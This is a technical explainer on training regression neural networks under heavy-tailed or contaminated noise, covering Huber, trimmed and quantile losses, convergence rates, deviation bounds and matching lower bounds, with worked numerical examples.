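# Training neural networks on heavy-tailed or contaminated data: which robustness guarantees hold

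## The noise problem and what a guarantee can mean

Robust statistics deals with data that contain extreme or erroneous observations. It took shape in the 1960s, largely through the work of Peter Huber, and now includes many estimators with proven guarantees. Most of the proofs concern small models, such as a mean or a linear regression. Deep neural networks are far more flexible, and those that predict a number are usually trained by least squares, which is sensitive to extreme observations. Researchers have tried to apply robust methods to networks since the 1990s, and more recently to extend the guarantees as well.

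The basic task is regression. The training data are n pairs (X, Y), where X is a list of inputs, such as the size, age and location of a flat, and Y is a number to predict, such as its rent. The standard model is Y = f₀(X) + noise, where f₀ is an unknown function and the noise has mean zero at every value of X. Training fits a network function f to the observed Y, in the hope that f will also be close to f₀. The difference r = Y − f(X) is the residual. Least squares minimises the average of r², so a residual ten times as large contributes a hundred times as much to that average.

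All of this noise enters the data before training. Many authors also use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker slightly changes after the network has been trained. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, distinguishes the two problems because adversarial examples normally do not affect training.

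### One outlier and three estimates

The noise problem arises even without a neural network. Suppose a laboratory weighs the same object seven times and gets 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.4 grams. The mean and the median are both 10.0. If a clerk misplaces the decimal point in the last reading and enters 104, the mean rises to 23.4 while the median stays at 10.0.

The Huber estimate is a compromise between them. It is the value m at which the residuals add up to zero after any residual beyond a threshold τ is clipped to τ. With τ = 0.5, the correct readings all lie within 0.5 of their mean, so the Huber estimate equals the mean. After the clerk's error, the six good readings contribute 59.6 − 6m and the bad one contributes 0.5, which gives m = 60.1/6, or about 10.02. If the clerk had typed 1,040, the mean would have been 157 and the Huber estimate would still be 10.02.

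Under Gaussian noise, the median's variance in large samples is about 57% higher than the mean's. If the noise is skewed, the median also estimates a different quantity from the mean. Clipping has a weaker version of the same effect.

### Genuine extremes and false observations

An extreme Y can come from heavy-tailed noise or from contamination. With heavy-tailed noise, every observation is genuine, but the quantity itself sometimes takes extreme values, as insurance claims do. The usual assumption is that the noise has a finite p-th moment, meaning that the average of |noise|ᵖ is below some constant. *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2022) makes this assumption for deep networks. It limits how often large errors occur. If the moment is 1, the chance of an error above t is at most 1/tᵖ. The largest error among 10,000 observations can then be of the order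 of 10,000^(1/p), which is 100 for p = 2 and 10 for p = 4. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 would seldom produce an error above 5 in a sample of that size.

In contaminated data, some observations are not genuine. Huber's ε-contamination model describes the data as draws from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the well-behaved distribution of interest, Q is arbitrary and ε is the contaminated fraction. Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar (2019), in *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation*, note that the heavy-tailed and contamination models have different targets. Under heavy tails the analyst wants the mean of the distribution that produced the data, extremes included, while under contamination the target is the mean of P alone. In an income survey, a real billionaire's income belongs in the average, but an income with three extra zeros typed by mistake does not. The two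 entries may look identical in the file, so choosing a model means making an assumption about where the data came from.

When data are heavy-tailed but have finite variance, the error of a good estimator goes to zero as the sample size n grows. With contamination, if we know only that the variance of P is at most σ², an error of order σ√ε remains however large n is.

*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) considers a harsher form of contamination, in which an adversary with unlimited computing power inspects the whole clean sample and then changes any ε fraction of it at will. This adversary can overwrite exactly the observations that matter most, whereas the bad points in Huber's model do not depend on the good ones.

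Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that a guarantee against adversarial corruption also covers heavy-tailed noise, but a guarantee for heavy-tailed noise need not cover corruption. If an estimator withstands the adversary with probability 9/10 at some constant ε below 0.1, it reaches the same accuracy on an uncorrupted sample, heavy-tailed or not, with probability at least 1 − exp(−cn), where c is a positive constant. The converse fails even for estimating the mean of a high-dimensional distribution, where some estimators that are optimal under heavy tails break down under adversarial corruption. The proof requires an estimator with no internal randomness, so a network that starts from random weights qualifies only if its random seed is fixed in advance.

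A moment condition still allows a limited form of contamination. Fan and colleagues observe that noise with a finite p-th moment includes mixtures in which a share ε of the errors comes from a much wider Gaussian, with standard deviation ε^(−1/p). The wide part has a p-th moment of order 1/ε but occurs only with probability ε, so its contribution to the total moment stays constant. If 1% of the observations are outliers of this kind, their standard deviation may be 10 for p = 2 but only about 3.2 for p = 4. A single outlier among n observations may reach a size of about n^(1/p). The moment condition does not allow a fixed share of outliers to be arbitrarily large.

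Prasad and colleagues make the same connection in the opposite direction, treating the part of a heavy-tailed distribution that lies beyond some radius R from its mean as contamination. Discarding the points outside R makes the average more stable but shifts the value it estimates, so R has to be chosen to balance the two effects. Every loss function with a threshold involves a similar trade-off when the noise is asymmetric.

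The harm from corruption also depends on whether it affects the input X or the output Y. A corrupted output gives one observation a large residual, but a corrupted input can do more harm in a linear regression. This is because a point with an extreme X value, called a leverage point, can strongly affect the fitted slope.

The effect of corrupted inputs is less clear for neural networks. Liu (1993), in *Robust Parameter Estimation and Model Selection for Neural Network Regression*, concluded that conventional backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients, is robust to corrupted inputs but not to corrupted outputs. Werner is more cautious, noting that a huge input can either blow up the first layer's weights or push a neuron into a flat region of its response curve, where the observation has no effect on that neuron's weights. Which happens depends on the architecture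 and the starting weights. Fan and colleagues avoid the issue by restricting all inputs to the unit cube.

In classification, unlike regression, label errors have no magnitude, so the relevant facts are how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Losses that limit the pull of a residual

Most robust training methods are forms of M-estimation. The analyst chooses a loss ρ and looks for the f that minimises the sum of ρ(Y − f(X)) over the training data. The derivative ψ = ρ′ measures an observation's pull, which is how strongly it draws the fit towards itself. The table gives the loss and the magnitude of the pull for a residual of size a = |r|. The pull has the same sign as r.

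| Loss | Value ρ | Size of the pull ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | a²/2 | a |
| Absolute | a | 1 (no derivative at 0) |
| Huber, threshold τ | a²/2 up to τ, then τa − τ²/2 | a up to τ, then τ |
| Tukey's biweight, cutoff k | 1 − (1 − a²/k²)³ up to k, then 1 | (6a/k²)(1 − a²/k²)² up to k, then 0 |
| Trimmed squares, keeping h of n | a²/2 if among the h smallest, otherwise 0 | a if among the h smallest, otherwise 0 |

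The absolute and Huber losses bound the pull. Tukey's biweight is a redescending loss. Its pull grows until a reaches about 0.45k, then shrinks, and is zero from k onwards, so a gross outlier has no effect. A common setting, k = 4.685 in units of the noise scale, keeps 95% of the efficiency of least squares under Gaussian noise. Redescending losses can work poorly early in training, because a network with random weights is wrong almost everywhere, and a good observation in a region it has not yet learnt looks just like an outlier.

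Werner stresses that trimming is not strictly a loss function, because whether an observation is kept depends on the ranking of all n residuals. With h = 6, trimming drops the reading of 104 from the seven weighings and returns the mean of the other six, 9.93.

Up to sign, the gradient of the loss with respect to any network weight is ψ(r) times the derivative of f with respect to that weight. The choice of loss controls only ψ(r). A corrupted input can make the derivative of f large, so bounding ψ does not by itself protect against leverage points.

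Engineers began training networks with such losses in the 1990s. Kordos and Rusiecki (2015), in *Reducing noise impact on MLP training*, trace this work back to Chen and Jain, who in 1994 used a loss that partly excluded residuals above an estimated scale. Liano (1996), in *Robust error measure for supervised neural network learning with outliers*, proposed the loss log(1 + r²/2), which became the most popular of the early methods, mainly because it is simple. Its derivative, r/(1 + r²/2), peaks at r = √2 and then falls off roughly as 2/r. This is the maximum-likelihood loss for noise with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

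*Robust LTS Backpropagation Learning Algorithm* (Rusiecki, 2007) applied trimmed squares to network training. The algorithm first trains with ordinary least squares to get sensible weights, then begins to trim. In one test, a network with ten hidden neurons learnt the curve y = x^(−2/3) from data with planted outliers, and Rusiecki averaged the error on clean test points over 100 runs. Under squared loss, large outliers in 10% of the outputs raised that error from 0.0007 to 1.79. Liano's loss kept it to 0.0050. Trimming kept it to 0.0051 when the median residual determined how many points to drop, but only to 0.063 when Rusiecki fixed the number beforehand. On clean data, the median-based version nearly doubled the error, to 0.0013. With outliers in 10% of the inputs, every method's error was between 0.010 and 0.015, which fits Liu's conclusion better than the worry about leverage points.

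These were small experiments on known curves, with no supporting theorem. Theory has developed slowly, and Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, still describe it as absent or confined to narrow settings for most robust regression networks.

### The networks in the theorems

A theorem needs a precisely defined set of functions, usually the class of ReLU networks with depth L and width N, meaning L hidden layers of N neurons each. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants and replaces negative entries with zero. This last operation, max(0, x), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A final linear step produces one number. Fan and colleagues also truncate the output at ±M, the bound they assume for f₀.

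Every function in this class is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet at creases. The number of creases can multiply from layer to layer, because each new layer creases a surface that already has them, whereas extra width adds creases side by side. A network of constant width can produce a sawtooth with about 2ᵏ teeth using a number of layers proportional to k, while a network with a single hidden layer would need on the order of 2ᵏ neurons.

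A deeper and wider network has a smaller approximation error, which is the distance from f₀ to the nearest function in the class, but it can also fit individual noisy points more easily. The complexity of the class grows as (NL)², up to a logarithm, and the error bounds depend on the effective sample size ñ, which is n divided by that complexity. A network of depth 5 and width 20 has (NL)² = 10,000, so 100,000 observations give an ñ of about 10, even before accounting for the logarithms. If a network has more weights than observations, and so is perhaps large enough to fit every label exactly, ñ falls below 1 and bounds of this type give no useful information.

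### Five meanings of "robust"

"Robust" can refer to any of five properties of a training method: a convergence rate, a deviation bound, bounded influence, a high breakdown point, or good behaviour of the training algorithm. A method can have one without having the others.

A convergence rate describes how fast the distance between the fitted function and f₀ shrinks as n grows. Halving the error takes four times the data at a rate of n^(−1/2) and sixteen times at n^(−1/4). A rate omits constants, so it does not give the error at any particular n. It usually applies to the empirical risk minimiser, the function in the class with the lowest average training loss, which gradient descent may never find. Fan and colleagues allow for an imperfect search by adding an optimisation error to their bound, but the theorem does not determine how large that error is in practice.

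Deviation bounds limit the error from an unlucky sample. If the variance σ² is only known to be finite, the error that a sample mean exceeds with probability δ can be as large as σ/√(nδ). For Gaussian data it is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n). At δ = 0.001, the factors multiplying σ/√n are about 32 and 2.6. Some estimators achieve the Gaussian form, known as a sub-Gaussian deviation bound, assuming only finite variance. The median of means, for example, splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. These bounds still assume that every observation is genuine. If a fraction ε of the data is contaminated, the bound needs another term that depends on ε.

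The influence function measures the effect of a tiny contamination at a single point z. If T(P) is the model fitted to the distribution P, and δ_z is the distribution that puts all its mass on z, the influence function is the limit of [T((1 − ε)P + εδ_z) − T(P)]/ε as ε goes to zero. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean and so grows without limit as z moves away, but for the median it is bounded. Kordos and Rusiecki call ψ the "influence function". The two are proportional when estimating a single central value, but they can differ greatly in a network, where the influence function also depends on the inputs and the other weights. A bounded influence function limits the effect of vanishingly small contamination, but it does not determine what happens when 10% of the data are wrong together.

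The breakdown point is the smallest contaminated fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. In the weighing example, one wrong reading can ruin the mean, but it takes four to ruin the median. Replacing the three largest readings with readings of 104 would move the Huber estimate only to 10.23. The highest possible breakdown point for such estimates is one half. Only unlimited error counts as breakdown, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred may still count as unbroken. For networks, "arbitrarily bad" has to be defined differently, because a network whose outputs are limited to ±M cannot make an unlimited error on any data. Werner therefore counts a network as broken when its weights can grow without limit during training.

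A training algorithm can be well behaved in the sense that the loss never rises from one step to the next, or that the weights converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point may be far from f₀, so Ghosh and Jana are right to prove this sort of convergence separately from their results on influence and breakdown. Small, stable steps can also be mistaken for robustness. Werner argues that with clipped gradients and early stopping, the weights cannot move far, so the network never breaks down, however bad the data. Stopping any algorithm straight after initialisation would have the same result, so Werner's definition of breakdown excludes early stopping. Showing that early stopping brings the predictions closer to f₀ requires a separate argument about which parts of the data a network fits first.

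## Theorems on heavy-tailed noise: how fast robustly trained networks converge

Most early convergence theorems for deep regression networks assumed bounded noise or noise with Gaussian-like tails. *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) assumes only a finite p-th moment for some p greater than 1. Its theorem covers every Lipschitz loss, meaning one whose slope never exceeds some constant λ. The absolute loss has λ = 1 and the Huber loss has λ = τ. The Cauchy and Tukey losses are also Lipschitz, but squared loss is not, because its slope grows with the residual.

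The theorem concerns the excess risk, which is the fitted network's average loss on new data minus the lowest average loss that any function could achieve. Let f* be the function that achieves this minimum. For a network of depth L and width N, and leaving out logarithms, the expected excess risk is at most of the order of

λ(NL)²/n^(1−1/p)

plus a term for how closely such a network can approximate f*. The displayed term shrinks like 1/√n when p = 2 and almost like 1/n when p is very large, so heavier tails mean slower learning.

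Shen and colleagues also fitted networks to four standard test curves. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 for 80% of the errors and 100 for the other 20%. Least squares failed to recover the curves, while the absolute, Huber and Cauchy losses gave reasonable fits, and Huber's was the best.

Their theorem does not account for this difference. Fan and colleagues point out that it measures error by the robust loss relative to f*, whereas the analyst usually wants the distance to f₀, the conditional mean. The functions f* and f₀ generally differ when the noise is skewed. The bound is also too loose to show that the Huber loss is better than least squares, though this does not mean it is worse. For p = 2, a network with NL = 100 (depth 5 and width 20, say) and n = 100 million, the bound of Shen and colleagues, translated into a distance, allows the Huber fit a random error of order √τ, which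 exceeds 1 for any threshold τ above 1. Fan and colleagues prove a bound of order 0.1 for least squares on the same data.

### The parts of the error

Fan and colleagues measure error by the L₂ distance, which is the root mean square of f(X) − f₀(X) over new inputs X. Their bound depends on the quantity s = NL/√n, which is 1/√ñ when logarithms are left out. This is the random error that a network of the given size would have under sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For p ≥ 2 and a large enough threshold, the L₂ error of a Huber-trained network is at most of the order of

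A + τ^(1−p) + min(s√τ, s^(1−1/p)),

where A is the approximation error. The formula leaves out the optimisation error.

The approximation error A depends only on f₀ and the size of the network, not on the noise.

The term τ^(1−p) is the bias from clipping. Suppose the noise is 99 with probability 1% and −1 otherwise, so its mean is zero. A Huber fit with τ = 10 counts each error above 10 as 10, so the fitted value is about 0.90 below the true mean. With τ = 50 it is about 0.49 below, and with τ = 99 the bias vanishes. In each case the bias is close to the average amount that clipping removes from the noise. When |noise| exceeds τ, it is at most |noise|ᵖ/τ^(p−1), so if the p-th moment is finite, the average amount removed is at most of order τ^(1−p). Doubling τ therefore halves this bound on the bias when p = 2 and divides it by eight when p = 4.

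Under sub-Gaussian noise, the bias falls exponentially in τ. Fan and colleagues show that a threshold of σ√(2 log n), about 4.3σ for 10,000 observations, makes the bias negligible. Huber training then converges at the same rate as least squares.

The last term is the stochastic error, which comes from having a finite sample. It grows with √τ because of how chance fluctuations in the sample affect training. If a network's distance r from f₀ is larger than the bias, its true average loss exceeds that of f₀ by an amount of order r². Training can still select this network if the fluctuations cancel the difference. Across all networks within distance r, the fluctuations are at most of order rs + τs². The rs term is ordinary sampling noise, which becomes small for networks close to f₀. The τs² term arises because a network can bend towards roughly (NL)² isolated points, a share s² of the data,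 each of which can pull with force up to τ. Training can therefore select a network at distance r only if r² is at most of order rs + τs². For τ above 1, this limits r to the order of s√τ.

Because the noise has p finite moments, the largest errors (the top fraction s² of the data) have a typical size of at most s^(−2/p). Once τ exceeds this size, clipping hardly affects the fit, so raising τ further leaves the stochastic error at the least-squares value of s^(1−1/p).

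Linear regression does not have this problem. A linear function cannot move towards one observation without changing its predictions everywhere else, so with finite variance both least squares and Huber regression converge at n^(−1/2). Robust training protects a linear model against unlucky samples but does not improve the rate. Fan and colleagues prove that for deep networks it also improves the rate.

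### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold increases the bias and a high one increases the stochastic error. The best order of τ makes the two equal:

τ^(1−p) = s√τ, which gives τ = s^(−2/(2p−1)) and an error of s^(1−1/(2p−1)).

Fan and colleagues call this method adaptive Huber regression because τ changes with the sample size, the network and the noise. The table shows the case p = 2 and s = 0.01, with all constants set to 1. This case corresponds to the earlier example of NL = 100 and 100 million observations.

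| Threshold τ | Bias, 1/τ | Stochastic error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| 21.5 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| ∞ (least squares) | 0 | 0.100 |

At the best threshold, about 21.5, each Huber term is about 0.046, compared with 0.1 for least squares. The theorem uses the larger of the two terms and leaves out constants, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. If we add the two terms instead, the Huber total is 0.093 and the advantage almost disappears. The advantage is clearer with more data. With a hundred times as many observations and the same network, s falls to 0.001, the best threshold rises to 100, and each Huber term is 0.01, compared with 0.032 for least squares.

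This also shows why a fixed threshold is a poor choice when the noise is skewed. If τ stays at 21.5 as the sample grows, the stochastic error keeps falling but the bias does not. The ideal threshold depends on p, which nobody knows in practice, and on the size of the p-th moment. Fan and colleagues note that switching from squared to Huber loss takes one line of code in a standard library, but their theorem does not show how to estimate the right τ from the data.

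### Convergence rates

The calculation so far holds the network's size fixed. To derive a convergence rate, we also let the network grow with n, so that the approximation error shrinks too. How fast it shrinks depends on the dimension-adjusted smoothness γ, which is the smoothness of f₀ divided by the number of variables f₀ effectively depends on.

Fan and colleagues use a model in which f₀ is a chain of simpler functions, each taking only a few inputs. The hardest of these functions to estimate, the one with the lowest ratio of smoothness to number of inputs, determines γ. Suppose f₀ has ten inputs but combines them two at a time, using functions of smoothness 2, whose slopes change at a bounded rate. Then γ = 2/2 = 1. A general function of ten variables with the same smoothness has γ = 2/10 = 0.2. Under sub-Gaussian noise, the error falls as n^(−1/3) in the first case and as n^(−1/7) in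 the second. The network benefits from the structure of f₀ even when that structure is not specified in advance.

For a network of depth L and width N, up to logarithms, the approximation error is of order (NL)^(−2γ). The stochastic error has the form (NL/√n)^ν, where ν is 1 for sub-Gaussian noise, 1 − 1/(2p − 1) for adaptive Huber and 1 − 1/p for least squares with p moments. Setting the two errors equal gives a rate of

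n^(−γν/(2γ+ν)).

For p = 2 and γ = 1, adaptive Huber regression has ν = 2/3 and a rate of n^(−1/4), while least squares has ν = 1/2 and a rate of n^(−1/5). With sub-Gaussian noise, least squares would reach n^(−1/3), so halving its error would take 8 times as much data. Under heavy tails, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for adaptive Huber and 32 times as much for least squares. A lower bound in the same paper matches the heavy-tailed rates of both methods, up to logarithmic factors.

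The Huber loss has a smaller advantage when the noise has more finite moments. The next table gives the exponent a in the rate n^(−a) for γ = 1.

| Finite moments p | Adaptive Huber | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.321 | 0.310 |
| Sub-Gaussian noise | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The formulas imply that adaptive Huber regression with p moments converges as fast as least squares with 2p − 1 moments. This is equivalent to one extra moment at p = 2 and three at p = 4. The rate nevertheless improves less over least squares at p = 4, because least squares is already closer to the sub-Gaussian limit.

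Heavier tails also call for smaller networks, so a network sized for Gaussian noise will be too large for heavy-tailed data. With p = 2 and γ = 1, the product of depth and width should double when the data grow 64-fold under sub-Gaussian noise. Under heavy-tailed noise, it should double only when the data grow 256-fold for adaptive Huber and 1,024-fold for least squares.

### Symmetric noise

All of these rates allow for skewed noise. If the noise is symmetric around zero at every X, clipping removes equal amounts from large positive and large negative errors, so the Huber loss has no bias at any threshold. The analyst can keep τ constant, and the stochastic error returns to order s. Fan and colleagues prove that a Huber-trained network reaches the sub-Gaussian rate in this case, which is n^(−1/3) when γ = 1. The proof requires only that the average absolute error is finite, so the variance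 can be infinite.

Symmetric noise does not improve the convergence rate of least squares, because the noise that Fan and colleagues construct to slow it down is itself symmetric. Under symmetric noise, the rate for the Huber loss improves from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/3), while the rate for least squares stays at n^(−1/5). The illustration by Shen and colleagues also used symmetric noise, so it shows the Huber loss under favourable conditions and does not test the trade-off between bias and stochastic error that arises with skewed data such as insurance claims or incomes.

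Symmetric noise helps only if the clipping applies to residuals. A simpler approach clips the outputs Y at ±τ before training and then uses ordinary least squares. Suppose f₀(X) = 8 at some X and the noise is +5 or −5 with equal probability, so the outputs are 13 and 3. Clipping at τ = 10 reduces the 13 to 10, and the mean drops from 8 to 6.5. The residuals from the true value are +5 and −5, so the Huber loss leaves the fit at 8, even with τ = 5. Fan and colleagues expect clipped outputs to give a bound comparable to adaptive Huber's under skewed noise, but not the faster rate under symmetric noise.

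### Unlucky samples

A convergence rate describes the error on a typical sample. Fan and colleagues also bound the chance of a larger error, and this bound depends on the Huber threshold τ. If τ is at most of order ñ^(1/p), the chance that a Huber fit exceeds its usual error by a factor D falls exponentially in D². For larger thresholds, and for least squares, the bound includes a term of order D^(−2p), which falls much more slowly. In the running example, with p = 2 and ñ = 10,000, the change happens at about τ = 100. An analyst who does not know p could easily choose τ = 200 and lose the stronger guarantee.

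Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, which they revised in November 2026, remove this restriction. For p ≥ 2, any finite threshold above a fixed minimum and any failure probability δ, they prove that the error is at most of order

A + τ^(1−p) + min(s√τ, s^(1−1/p)) + √(τ log(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the last term depends on δ, so bad luck no longer multiplies the approximation error and the bias, as it does in the earlier bound.

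With n = 100 million, τ = 200 and δ = 0.001, the last term is about 0.004, while the stochastic error is 0.1. For least squares at the same δ, the bound of Fan and colleagues multiplies 0.1 by about 5.6, giving 0.56. Ignoring constants, a badly tuned Huber loss can therefore have a much better guarantee than least squares on a bad sample, even when it is no more accurate on a typical one.

The improvement comes from a different method of proof. Fan and colleagues divide the networks into shells at increasing distances from f₀ and truncate the noise in each shell. The chance that some error exceeds the truncation level produces the slowly falling term. Ding and colleagues instead use the convexity of the Huber loss. If the fitted function were far from a good network, every function on the straight line between the two would have a training loss no higher than the good network's. The proof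 therefore has to rule out such functions only at a single distance, not in every shell. It requires the loss to be convex in the function's values but not in the network's weights. Tukey's biweight and other redescending losses are not convex even in the function's values, so this proof does not cover them.

The result holds for every finite τ but does not cover least squares, which is the Huber loss with τ = ∞, because the last term grows with √τ and becomes infinite. If τ is larger than any residual that arises in a particular dataset, the Huber and least-squares fits to that dataset are identical. They differ in the rare samples with larger errors, where only the Huber loss limits the influence of those errors. Raising τ weakens this protection. With τ = n = 100 million and δ = 0.001, the last term is about 2.8. The bound then gives no information if f₀ and the network's outputs both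 lie between −1 and 1, because their distance cannot exceed 2.

The theorem also assumes a threshold fixed before anyone sees the data. To compare K thresholds from a list drawn up in advance, an analyst can apply the theorem to each one with failure probability δ/K. All K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and log(2/δ) becomes log(2K/δ). For 20 thresholds and δ = 0.001, the logarithm rises from 7.6 to 10.6, so choosing from a short list loosens the bounds only slightly.

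### Noise with infinite variance

Ding and colleagues also cover noise with between one and two finite moments, which has a mean but infinite variance. For moderate thresholds, the stochastic error is then of order τ/√ñ instead of √(τ/ñ), so it rises faster with τ. The bias is still τ^(1−p), and the best threshold again makes the two equal.

For p = 1.5, solving τ^(−1/2) = τ/√ñ gives τ = ñ^(1/3) and an error of order ñ^(−1/6). With ñ = 10,000, the threshold is about 21.5, as it was for p = 2, but the error is 0.215 instead of 0.046. The least-squares bound is also of order ñ^(−1/6), so the Huber loss has no proven advantage on a typical sample, although it provably protects against unlucky ones.

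One method may still be better than the other, because this comparison is between upper bounds, and the Huber bound is probably not tight. As p falls to just below 2, the guaranteed error at the best threshold jumps from order ñ^(−1/3) to about ñ^(−1/4), although the noise has hardly changed. This is probably because the bound allows the clipped noise to have a mean square as large as τ². With 1.5 finite moments, the mean square is at most of order √τ. A proof that used this smaller bound might restore some of the Huber loss's advantage.

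Infinite variance also increases the gap between networks and linear models. Ding and colleagues show that with p = 1.5, least squares in a linear model with d inputs has an error of order (d/n)^(1/3), while the stochastic error of networks is of order ñ^(−1/6). Halving these errors takes 8 times the data in the linear model and 64 times for a network of fixed size. If the noise has only one finite moment and may be skewed, the error is not guaranteed to go to zero even in linear regression.

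### Quantile regression

All these moment conditions come from estimating a mean, which depends on how large the extreme values are, whereas a quantile depends only on how many observations lie on each side of it. Quantile regression at level q weights each unit of error by q when the prediction is too low and by 1 − q when it is too high. With q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute loss and its target is the conditional median.

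For deep quantile regression, Ding and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to logarithms, the error is at most of order

A + √(log(2/δ)/ñ),

with no moment condition at all. The result covers even Cauchy noise. If the conditional quantile has γ = 1, a network of suitable size reaches n^(−1/3), the rate that least squares achieves only under much lighter tails.

The theorem replaces moment assumptions with a condition on the density of Y given X, which must be bounded everywhere and stay above some positive constant near the target quantile. If few observations fall near the quantile, moving the fitted value hardly changes how many lie on each side, so the data do not determine the quantile precisely. Extreme quantiles are hard to estimate for this reason. At the 99.9% level of a heavy-tailed distribution, the density may be tiny, and the theorem can still apply,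 but the constant in its bound becomes large.

This guarantee does not extend to estimating a mean, because the median can be far from the mean. If 99 of 100 policyholders claim nothing and one claims 10,000, the median claim is 0 and the mean is 100, so an insurer that set its premiums by the median would collect nothing. The median can replace the mean if the noise is symmetric, but in that case a Huber network with a constant threshold reaches the rate n^(−1/3), provided the average absolute error is finite.

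### Worst-case error, expected shortfall and dependent data

An L₂ bound limits the average error over the inputs, so a network can satisfy it and still be badly wrong in a small region. This matters if, for example, a doctor uses the network's prediction for one unusual patient. The uniform norm instead measures the largest error over all inputs.

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that ReLU networks trained by least squares can do poorly by this measure even when the noise is bounded. With d ≥ 2 inputs and sufficiently large networks, the worst-case error can fall no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth f₀ is. With ten inputs, halving the worst-case error at this rate takes about 2,000 times as much data. For a general function of ten inputs with smoothness 2, the same networks can reach an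 L₂ rate of n^(−1/7), so halving the L₂ error takes 128 times as much data.

The reason is that piecewise linear functions can have narrow spikes, which add little to the average error. A function with many bounded derivatives cannot rise and fall so abruptly. Suppose two inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit square and the L₂ error is 0.01. If only the first derivatives of the error are bounded, its peak can be of order 0.1. With ten bounded derivatives, the peak is at most of order 0.015. These figures ignore constants and the size of the derivatives.

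The paper therefore replaces ReLU with smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in current language models. For Huber regression with these activations, it extends the protection against unlucky samples to the uniform norm. The rates adapt to a target made of simpler functions, as they do in L₂, and similar results hold for quantile and logistic regression. The Huber loss limits the effect of extreme outputs by clipping residuals, while a smooth activation limits how sharply the fitted function can spike between observations.

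Some analysts want the average of the worst outcomes, such as an investment's average return in its worst 5% of months. This quantity is called the expected shortfall, and regression can estimate how it depends on X in two steps. A quantile network first estimates q(X), the 5% quantile. A second network then predicts the constructed output

Z = q(X) + min(Y − q(X), 0)/0.05,

whose mean at each X is exactly the expected shortfall. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies the lower tail twentyfold, and the min discards the upper tail, so the noise in Z is skewed even if the noise in Y is symmetric. The second step therefore cannot rely on the faster rate for symmetric noise.

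If q(X) were known and the expected shortfall were bounded, the theorem of Fan and colleagues for skewed noise would apply directly to a Huber fit of Z, and only the lower tail of Y would need finite moments. Estimating q(X) has a limited effect because the mean of Z, as a function of q, has zero slope at the true quantile. A small error in the estimate therefore shifts the target of the Huber fit only by the order of the error squared.

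All of these theorems assume independent observations, but successive financial returns often depend on each other. Extremes then tend to cluster, so a sample contains less information than the same number of independent observations would. In their work on Huber and quantile regression, Ding and colleagues name weakly dependent time series as a direction for future research.

### Shared assumptions

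The Huber theorems assume that a known M bounds both f₀ and the network's outputs, and they require a threshold of at least 4M, or more if the noise has a large p-th moment. For example, if expected rents range from 0 to 3,000 euros a month, subtracting 1,500 from all of them gives M = 1,500, so the theorems cover only thresholds of 6,000 euros or more. Such a threshold limits the effect of a misplaced decimal point but not that of a 5,000-euro error. In practice, the threshold is often close to the typical size of the noise, and the theorems do not cover that choice if the predictions vary much more than the noise. The quantile theorem needs no threshold, but it also requires bounded network outputs.

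The theorems also concern networks whose training loss is close to the lowest achievable by any network of the same size. Ding and colleagues show that if the average training loss exceeds this minimum by ε, the Huber bound grows by about √ε. This increase stays below the 0.046 of the running example only if ε is less than about 0.002. The condition is difficult to check because nobody can compute the minimum for a network of realistic size.

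Ding and colleagues argue that the gap is often negligible because large modern networks reach extremely small training losses. A loss near zero does prove that ε is small, because the loss cannot be negative. With noisy data, however, a network can reach such a loss only by fitting the noise almost exactly, which generally takes a network too large for the bound to be informative. In a network small enough for the bound to be useful, the minimum loss is well above zero and unknown, so a low training loss does not prove that ε is small.

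The required amount of data grows with the square of NL. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons would need a trillion observations to reduce s to 0.01, compared with 100 million for the small network in the running example.

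## Lower bounds: why a more flexible network is easier to mislead

An upper bound limits how large an error can be, but it may be loose. If the bound for the Huber loss is smaller than the bound for least squares, the difference might come from the proofs rather than the methods. A lower bound removes this doubt by giving data that satisfy the same assumptions and on which the method has an error that large. Once the two bounds match, only a different method or a stronger assumption can improve the guarantee.

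Fan and colleagues prove lower bounds for networks trained with the Huber loss or by least squares. The inputs are uniform on the unit cube, f₀ and the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the p-th moment of the noise is at most 1, with p ≥ 2. The target functions have dimension-adjusted smoothness of at most γ, which here means that no estimator can learn all of them at a rate faster than n^(−γ/(2γ+1)), even under Gaussian noise. As before, s = NL/√n for a network of depth L and width N.

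Their Theorem 4.1 holds for any depth, width and threshold τ above certain constants. For some target and some permitted noise, a network with almost the lowest training loss has an L₂ error of at least the order of

max{(NL)^(−2γ), τ^(1−p), min(s√τ, s^(1−1/p))},

leaving out logarithms, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. These are the approximation error, clipping bias and stochastic error of the upper bound. Theorem 4.2 covers least squares, where τ is infinite and the bias disappears:

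max{(NL)^(−2γ), s^(1−1/p)}.

No choice of depth, width and threshold can therefore guarantee a faster rate than the upper bounds give. Thresholds too small for the theorem to cover do not help either, because they leave a fixed bias when the noise is skewed.
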